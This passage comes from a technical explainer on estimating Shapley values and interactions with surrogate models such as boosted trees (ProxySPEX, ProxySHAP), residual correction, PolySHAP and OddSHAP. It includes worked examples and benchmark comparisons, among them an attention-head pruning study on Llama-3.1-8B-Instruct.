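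The check misses errors that move credit from one player to another. Suppose the surrogate omits a term that equals 1 only when player 3 is absent and the other 19 are present. Player 3's Shapley value is then too high by 0.05, and each of the others is too low by 0.05/19. The values still have the correct sum, and R² is again about 0.999999.

The other problem with checking the sum of the Shapley values is that some methods always pass. Fumagalli and colleagues force their fitted function to equal the model on the empty and full coalitions, and KernelSHAP imposes the same condition. The Shapley values from both methods therefore always have the right sum, however inaccurate the individual values are.

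A stronger check draws test coalitions in proportion to their weights in the regression of Charnes and colleagues. Let ε_w be the surrogate's root-mean-square error on such coalitions, and let H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1). Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality with these weights gives

|error in φ_i| ≤ |gap|/n + √( 2H(n−1)/n ) · ε_w

The factor in front of ε_w is 2.6 for 20 players, 3.2 for 96 and 3.9 for 1,000, compared with 105 for 20 players under uniform masks. In the example with player 3, each draw has a 0.7% chance of being the coalition that the surrogate gets wrong, so 2,000 draws would include it about 15 times. Evaluating 2,000 test coalitions for the attention heads would take about an hour.

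## Fitted surrogates that supply the coefficients, and correcting their bias

A common way to get a coefficient list is to fit boosted trees, an ensemble of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX (Butler et al.) runs the model on randomly masked inputs and trains the trees to predict its output from which players are present. The coefficients can then be computed exactly from the trees, without querying the model again. But because these coefficients describe the trees rather than the model, the attributions can be wrong where the two differ.

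### From a tree to its Fourier coefficients

Each node of such a tree checks whether one player i is present and passes the coalition to one of two branches. Let s_i be +1 if i is absent and −1 if it is present. The node's function is then

(absent branch + present branch)/2 + s_i · (absent branch − present branch)/2

This equals the absent branch when s_i = 1 and the present branch when s_i = −1. Multiplying the parity function of a set T by s_i gives the parity function of T∪{i}. So if the absent and present branches have coefficients A(T) and P(T), the node has coefficient (A(T) + P(T))/2 for T and (A(T) − P(T))/2 for T∪{i}. A leaf has a single coefficient, its own value, for the empty set. ProxySPEX uses an algorithm from Gorji and colleagues to work up from the leaves to the root.

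The three-player game fits into a tree with four leaves. Without player 1, the output is 0. With player 1 but not player 2, it is 2. With both, it is 6 if player 3 is absent and −2 if player 3 is present. The recursion gives:

| Node | Nonzero coefficients |
|---|---|
| Player 3 (players 1 and 2 present) | 2 for ∅, 4 for {3} |
| Player 2 (player 1 present) | 2 for ∅, 2 for {3}, −2 for {2,3} |
| Player 1 (root) | 1 for ∅, −1 for {1}, 1 for {3}, −1 for {1,3}, −1 for {2,3}, 1 for {1,2,3} |

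The last row is the game's spectrum, as computed earlier from its Möbius coefficients.

Each split on the path to a leaf can double the number of coefficients that the leaf contributes to, so a leaf at depth d contributes to at most 2^d coefficients. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves and therefore at most 4^d coefficients, and an ensemble of T trees has O(T·4^d). For 100 trees of depth 10, the bound is about 105 million. Real ensembles can have far fewer coefficients if the number of leaves is also limited. LightGBM, a popular boosting library, allows 31 leaves per tree by default, which lowers the bound for these 100 trees to about 3 million.

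ProxySPEX then keeps only the largest coefficients. An optional last step refits their values to the original queries by regression if this lowers the cross-validation error.

Boosted trees suit this task because when a set of players has a large coefficient, its subsets often do too. Butler and colleagues took the sets with the largest coefficients in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, and found that on average more than 80% of their subsets with one player fewer were also among the largest. A tree adds one split at a time, so it finds {1,2,3} easily if {1} and {1,2} already matter. Using boosted trees, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of the earlier SPEX algorithm with about a tenth of the queries. Total time fell by less, about threefold for a small text classifier and fivefold for a larger image–text model.

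The same tendency is a weakness when a function contains an interaction but no effects from smaller subsets of its players. For a parity function of five players, splitting on any single player doesn't improve the prediction, so a tree has no basis for choosing one of the five first. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do poorly on functions made of ten such parities.

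### Pruning attention heads

In the attention-head study, Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to three groups of layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32). They used 120 history questions for the value function and held back another 111 for testing. For each group, they fitted ProxySPEX and the LASSO, a sparse regression without interactions, to the same 5,000 ablations. They then used an integer program to search for the best set of heads of a given size under each surrogate. A third method took the best of 5,000 random sets of that size.

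The heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher test accuracy than both alternatives in all three layer groups and at every pruning level tested. An accuracy of 60% on 111 questions has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so the individual gaps are hard to judge, and the consistent ordering is stronger evidence than any one comparison.

In the learned spectra, interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, also accounted for a larger share of the squared coefficients in later layers. The ablation method creates some of this interaction, because it scales up a layer's remaining output by a factor that depends on how many of the layer's heads are missing. But the same rule applies to every layer, so it does not obviously explain the increase.

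This experiment tests how well the surrogate guides pruning, but not the heads' Shapley values, which depend heavily on coalitions that random masks almost never include.

### Reading the scores off the leaves

To get attributions from a tree, we do not have to list its coefficients at all. Consider a leaf with value v that a coalition reaches only if r particular players are present and a others are absent. In a random order of arrival, one of the r players switches the leaf on if the other r − 1 come earlier and all a come later. One of the a players switches it off if all r come earlier and the other a − 1 come later. Counting the orders gives

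contribution to a required player: v · (r−1)! · a! / (r+a)!

contribution to an excluded player: −v · r! · (a−1)! / (r+a)!

For Banzhaf values, a leaf with value v contributes v/2^(r+a−1) to each player it requires and −v/2^(r+a−1) to each player it excludes. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) derives these formulas and similar ones for pairs. In the three-player tree, player 3's Shapley value is −8/3, the sum of −6/3 = −2 from the leaf with value 6, which excludes player 3, and −2/3 from the leaf with value −2, which requires player 3.

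Quadrature-TreeSHAP computes the same values by integrating the presence-probability curve, which for a required player is v · p^(r−1) · (1−p)^a. This integral equals the factorial formula above.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* extends the leaf formulas to any index that weights Möbius coefficients by size. Its method, ProxySHAP, expands the leaf into AND functions. Each consists of the r required players and some subset of the a excluded ones, with a minus sign if that subset has an odd number of members. Since the weights depend only on size, we can add up the AND functions by size instead of one by one. A set S of s players, u of which the leaf excludes, receives

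v · Σ_{i=0}^{a−u} (−1)^(u+i) · C(a−u, i) · q(r+u+i, s)

where q(t,s) is the weight that the index gives to the Möbius coefficient of a set of t players. For Shapley interactions, q(t,s) = 1/(t−s+1). The pair {1,3} then gets −6/2 from the leaf with value 6 and −2/2 from the leaf with value −2, which sum to −4, as before. If the path to a leaf does not check every player in S, the leaf contributes nothing.

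How much time direct formulas save depends on how many orders of interaction we want. A leaf at depth 10 contributes to 45 pairs but to as many as 1,024 Fourier coefficients, so direct formulas are much faster for pairs in deep trees. If we want interactions of every order, each leaf involves up to 1,024 sets and the advantage disappears. In trees of depth 3, a leaf has only eight Fourier terms, so both methods are fast. A coefficient list is still better for work beyond computing a fixed set of scores, such as searching for heads to prune or refitting the largest coefficients.

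The direct formulas also apply when the model itself is a tree ensemble and absent features come from a background dataset. Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, Woodelf, compares the explained input with a background point at each split on the path to a leaf. The feature must be present if only the input's value leads towards the leaf, and absent if only the background value does. If both do, the split imposes no condition, and if neither does, the leaf is unreachable. Woodelf groups rows that follow the same pattern, which avoids processing every pair of input and background point. With 3 million inputs, 5 million background rows and 127 features, it took 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method. For tree models of this size, there is little reason to compute a Fourier transform just to get SHAP values.

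### A bias that more queries cannot remove

If the surrogate's family of functions cannot represent f, its Shapley values can stay wrong however many queries we make.

The three-player game shows this with a surrogate that allows single effects and pairs but no triple. Suppose we query all eight coalitions and fit the surrogate by ordinary least squares, with equal weights. The best fit keeps every Fourier coefficient except that of the triple. Its Shapley values are 2, 0 and −2, whereas the game's are 4/3, −2/3 and −8/3. There are no coalitions left to query, so this error is permanent. (The surrogate's values are the game's exact Banzhaf values.)

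Boosted trees can represent any function of the masks if they grow deep enough, but restrictions on their depth, number and learning rate prevent this in practice. We can correct the resulting bias by estimating the surrogate's error, or by fitting the surrogate in a way that leaves no bias in the limit.

### Adding back the residual

Shapley values are linear, so for any surrogate g,

φ_i(f) = φ_i(g) + φ_i(f − g)

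The trees give φ_i(g) exactly. RegressionMSR, from Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, estimates the other term by sampling. If D(S) is the probability of drawing coalition S, the estimate is the average over the sampled coalitions of

[ f(S) − g(S) ] · w_i(S) / D(S)

where w_i(S) is the total weight of f(S) in player i's Shapley formula, positive if i belongs to S and negative if not. MSR stands for "maximum sample reuse", because every query contributes to the estimate for every player. Without a surrogate, the noise would depend on the size of f(S)². With one, it depends on the squared residual, which is small if the trees fit well.

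In the three-player game, the pairwise surrogate leaves a residual of +1 on coalitions of even size and −1 on those of odd size. The residual's Shapley value is −2/3 for each player. Adding this to the surrogate's Shapley values of 2, 0 and −2 gives the correct values.

This makes RegressionMSR a consistent estimator, since it gives the true values once every coalition has been queried, whatever the surrogate. At smaller budgets, the estimate can still be biased. Trees fit their training points too closely, so the residuals on those points are too small, and so is the correction. Witter and colleagues therefore also use cross-fitting, in which they split the queries into ten parts, train on nine, measure residuals on the tenth, and rotate. With trees, cross-fitting was more accurate in 90 of 112 combinations of dataset and weighting rule, but using all the queries for both training and measuring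 residuals was 2.6 to 9.9 times faster.

With 40 queries per player on eight datasets, the cross-fitted trees had an average error 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP, a version of KernelSHAP that gives every coalition size the same chance of being drawn. They were more accurate on seven of the eight datasets. The improvement ranged from almost none on a synthetic dataset with independent features to a factor of about 280 on a health survey, where the explained model was a random forest, which favours a surrogate made of trees.

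The gains were larger for other ways of weighting coalitions, such as weighted Banzhaf values, where the average error on the larger datasets was 390 times lower than the best earlier method's. A linear surrogate with the same correction reduced the error by a factor of 70, so much of the improvement comes from correcting the residual, and the trees reduce the error further.

### A polynomial fit with the right Shapley values

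*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) avoids the bias by changing how the surrogate is fitted. The surrogate is a polynomial, a weighted sum of AND functions with one term for each single player and one for each larger set the user chooses. It must equal f on the empty and full coalitions, and the other coalitions are weighted in the fit as in the regression of Charnes and colleagues. Splitting each coefficient equally among the members of its set gives the polynomial's Shapley values.

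When every coalition is available, these are exactly the Shapley values of f, even if the polynomial fits f badly. A geometric argument explains why. Treat each function as a point in a space with one coordinate per coalition, and measure distance by the weighted squared error. Let g be the polynomial closest to f. The difference f − g is perpendicular to every direction in which the polynomial can move, so Pythagoras's theorem gives, for any additive function h that satisfies the same two constraints,

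distance(f,h)² = distance(f,g)² + distance(g,h)²

The first term on the right does not depend on h, so the additive function closest to f is also the one closest to g. By the theorem of Charnes and colleagues, its slopes are the Shapley values of both f and g.

In the three-player game, the second-order PolySHAP fit consists of the Faith-Shap scores, and splitting the pair scores between their players gives Shapley values of 4/3, −2/3 and −8/3. The surrogate that gave 2, 0 and −2 came from the same family and used the same eight queries. Its values were wrong because it was fitted by ordinary least squares, which is the wrong criterion for Shapley values.

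KernelSHAP fits no terms for sets larger than one player, yet its Shapley values are exact in the limit. Terms for larger sets help because, in practice, far fewer than 2^n coalitions can be queried. On a sample of coalitions, whatever the polynomial cannot fit acts as noise, and adding terms reduces this noise. In tests on 15 value functions with 8 to 101 players, adding larger sets consistently improved the Shapley value estimates, provided there were enough queries to fit the extra terms.

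That condition quickly becomes hard to meet. A third-order polynomial for 101 players has 171,801 coefficients and needs at least as many queries, but the experiments stopped at 20,000. PolySHAP can instead include just some of the triples, but this brought only modest gains with 60 or more players.

### Querying each coalition with its complement

Many estimators use paired sampling, where they query each coalition S together with its complement. Experimenters had long known that this reduces error. It does so because the value function splits into even and odd parts, and only the odd part affects Shapley values.

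Let e and o be the surrogate's errors on the even and odd parts of f at S. The total error is e + o at S and e − o at the complement. If the fit gives both coalitions the same weight, their squared errors add up to

(e + o)² + (e − o)² = 2e² + 2o²

The cross terms cancel, so the fit splits into separate problems for the even and odd parts of f, and the even part does not affect the estimate of the odd part. Without pairing, the even part adds noise to the estimated odd coefficients. This argument requires a family of surrogates that also splits into even and odd functions, as polynomials with all terms up to a given degree do.

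Even-degree terms therefore become useless for Shapley values. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli and colleagues proved that, with paired sampling, KernelSHAP gives exactly the same Shapley values as the second-order polynomial. They conjectured a similar match between orders 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* proves the conjecture with the argument above.

Suppose the accuracy of the ablated language model depended only on single heads and pairs of heads. With 96 heads, such a function has 4,657 coefficients. Its odd part has 96, and the values on the empty and full coalitions fix the sum of those 96. Another 95 suitably varied pairs of coalitions would determine the rest, so 192 evaluations would give exact Shapley values without estimating the 4,560 pair coefficients.

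With pairing, m queries give only m/2 separate equations for the odd part. Pairing is not guaranteed to be worth this loss, but it was on every value function that Fumagalli and colleagues tested.

### OddSHAP

OddSHAP, the estimator from the same paper, combines paired sampling with a short list of odd-degree Fourier coefficients. It works as follows:

1. Draw coalitions so that every size is equally likely, and query each together with its complement.
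2. Fit boosted trees to the results and extract their Fourier coefficients, as in ProxySPEX.
3. Keep all the single players, plus the larger odd-degree sets with the biggest coefficients. The total is one coefficient for every ten queries.
4. Discard the trees' values for these coefficients and fit new ones to the odd part of f, with the weights of Charnes and colleagues.
5. Compute the Shapley values with the odd-degree formula.

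To ensure efficiency, the fit in step 4 must make the odd-degree coefficients add up to −(f(all players) − f(∅))/2. In the three-player game they add up to 1, as required.

The trees only determine which sets to include. A poor selection makes the estimate noisier, but the geometric argument for PolySHAP still applies and the limit stays correct. With fewer than ten queries per player, however, OddSHAP cannot fit even the single-player terms reliably, so it returns the trees' Shapley values without correction.

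Fitting too many coefficients reduces accuracy. With 10,000 queries and one coefficient for every ten, the error was at least 6 times lower than LeverageSHAP's on every value function, and 62 times lower on one. Accuracy fell with one coefficient for every two queries, as the regression began to fit noise. The regression also becomes slow at large budgets because its running time grows with the cube of the number of queries.

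### The benchmark, and FourierSHAP's place in it

Fumagalli and colleagues compared OddSHAP with other estimators on eight value functions, each for 30 predictions, with about 100 queries per player. The table gives average ranks over all eight, and mean squared errors in millionths for two of them, DistilBERT and Cancer. DistilBERT is a neural network that classifies 14-word film-review excerpts, and Cancer is a tree model with 30 features.

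| Method | Average rank | Error on DistilBERT | Error on Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 1.50 | 46 | 4.2 |
| RegressionMSR | 2.62 | 31 | 300 |
| LeverageSHAP | 3.25 | 77 | 32 |
| PolySHAP, third order | 3.25 | 80 | 40 |
| Boosted trees, uncorrected | 5.00 | 360 | 420 |
| Fixed design of Zhou and colleagues | 5.75 | 1,600 | 0.64 |
| FourierSHAP | 9.12 | 19,000 | 77,000 |

(PolySHAP and the fixed design have results for only four of the eight functions, so their ranks are not fully comparable.)

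On DistilBERT, adding the residual made the trees' values almost 12 times more accurate. On Cancer it helped much less, and RegressionMSR did worse than LeverageSHAP, which uses no trees. A consistent estimator can still be inaccurate at a realistic budget, because consistency only guarantees accuracy as the sample approaches all 2^30 coalitions.

The fixed design assumes that no interaction involves five or more players. This is nearly true of the tree models, and the design beat OddSHAP on Cancer by a factor of more than six. The design did badly on the neural networks, where the assumption is false because large sets hold a noticeable share of the squared coefficients. OddSHAP's main practical advantage is that it does not make this assumption.

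OddSHAP ranked first on the four functions with 60 or more players and second on the other four. All four large functions come from tree models, which probably helps OddSHAP because it uses trees to choose its coefficients. The only two neural networks in the benchmark had 14 and 16 players, and RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate than OddSHAP on both. The results therefore don't show which method would be best for a neural network with many more players, such as 96 attention heads.

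FourierSHAP came last, and on all eight functions it was less accurate than plain sampling without a surrogate. Fumagalli and colleagues do not report how many coefficients it kept or how they set up its search. They say all the flexible-budget methods use coalitions drawn at random by size, but FourierSHAP's usual transform selects its own queries. Without these details, readers cannot tell how much of the error comes from the method and how much from its configuration.

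The test also doesn't measure FourierSHAP's main advantage, reuse, because it treats each prediction as a new value function with its own small budget. On the largest dataset, Crime, each prediction used 11,126 coalitions, and each coalition required an average over 50 background rows, so explaining 30 predictions took almost 17 million runs of the model. FourierSHAP could use that many runs to compute a single reusable transform of the model, after binning the continuous features. The benchmark is therefore good evidence against FourierSHAP only for explaining one value function at a small budget.

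### When correcting interactions makes them worse

ProxySHAP can score pairs, which OddSHAP cannot do because it omits the even-degree coefficients. ProxySHAP computes the interactions of the fitted trees from their leaves, and can then estimate the interactions of the residual and add them, as RegressionMSR does for single players.

For interactions, the correction can add more error than it removes. With n players, m queries and all coalition sizes equally likely, the variance of the estimated correction for a single player's Shapley value is at most of order (log n)/m. For the interaction among a set of s ≥ 2 players, the bound is of order n^(s−1)/m. Both bounds also scale with the square of the largest residual.

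The cause is a few rare coalitions with very large multipliers. For example, with 96 heads, the coalition containing only a given pair has a correct weight of 1/95 in that pair's Shapley interaction, but the chance of drawing it is only about 1 in 442,000. To compensate, the estimator multiplies the coalition's residual by 4,656 whenever it appears. With 5,000 queries, it most likely won't appear, but if it does, 93% of its residual goes into the pair's score.

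*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* reports the effect of the correction on 32 tabular datasets. For pairs, the correction greatly reduced the error as the number of queries grew, but it helped less with more players. For larger sets, it could make the estimates worse in medium-sized games even with many queries. The paper recommends correcting interactions with fewer than 30 players, or with far more than n^(k−1) queries, where k is the largest set size of interest. For triples among 96 attention heads, n^(k−1) is 9,216, so 5,000 ablations are too few. For pairs it is only 96, but the correction helped medium-sized games in the experiments only above about 10,000 queries, so the uncorrected scores are probably safer for pairs too.

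Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than both ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method for interactions, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the tabular models were themselves boosted trees, which favours a surrogate of the same kind, but ProxySHAP also did better on image, language and graph networks. Tuning the trees' settings improved ProxySHAP further. In some games a simple polynomial surrogate was more accurate than the trees, though it requires too much computation when there are many players.

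In a test on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, ProxySHAP's bias correction made the calculation about ten times as long and did not improve the result. The test estimated second-order Faith-Banzhaf interactions for 200 image–caption pairs, with 60 to 72 image patches and words as the players. Exact values were not available at this size, so the test measured how much the match score changed when the highest-ranked players were inserted or deleted first. Uncorrected ProxySHAP did better than ProxySPEX and the regression method designed for this task.
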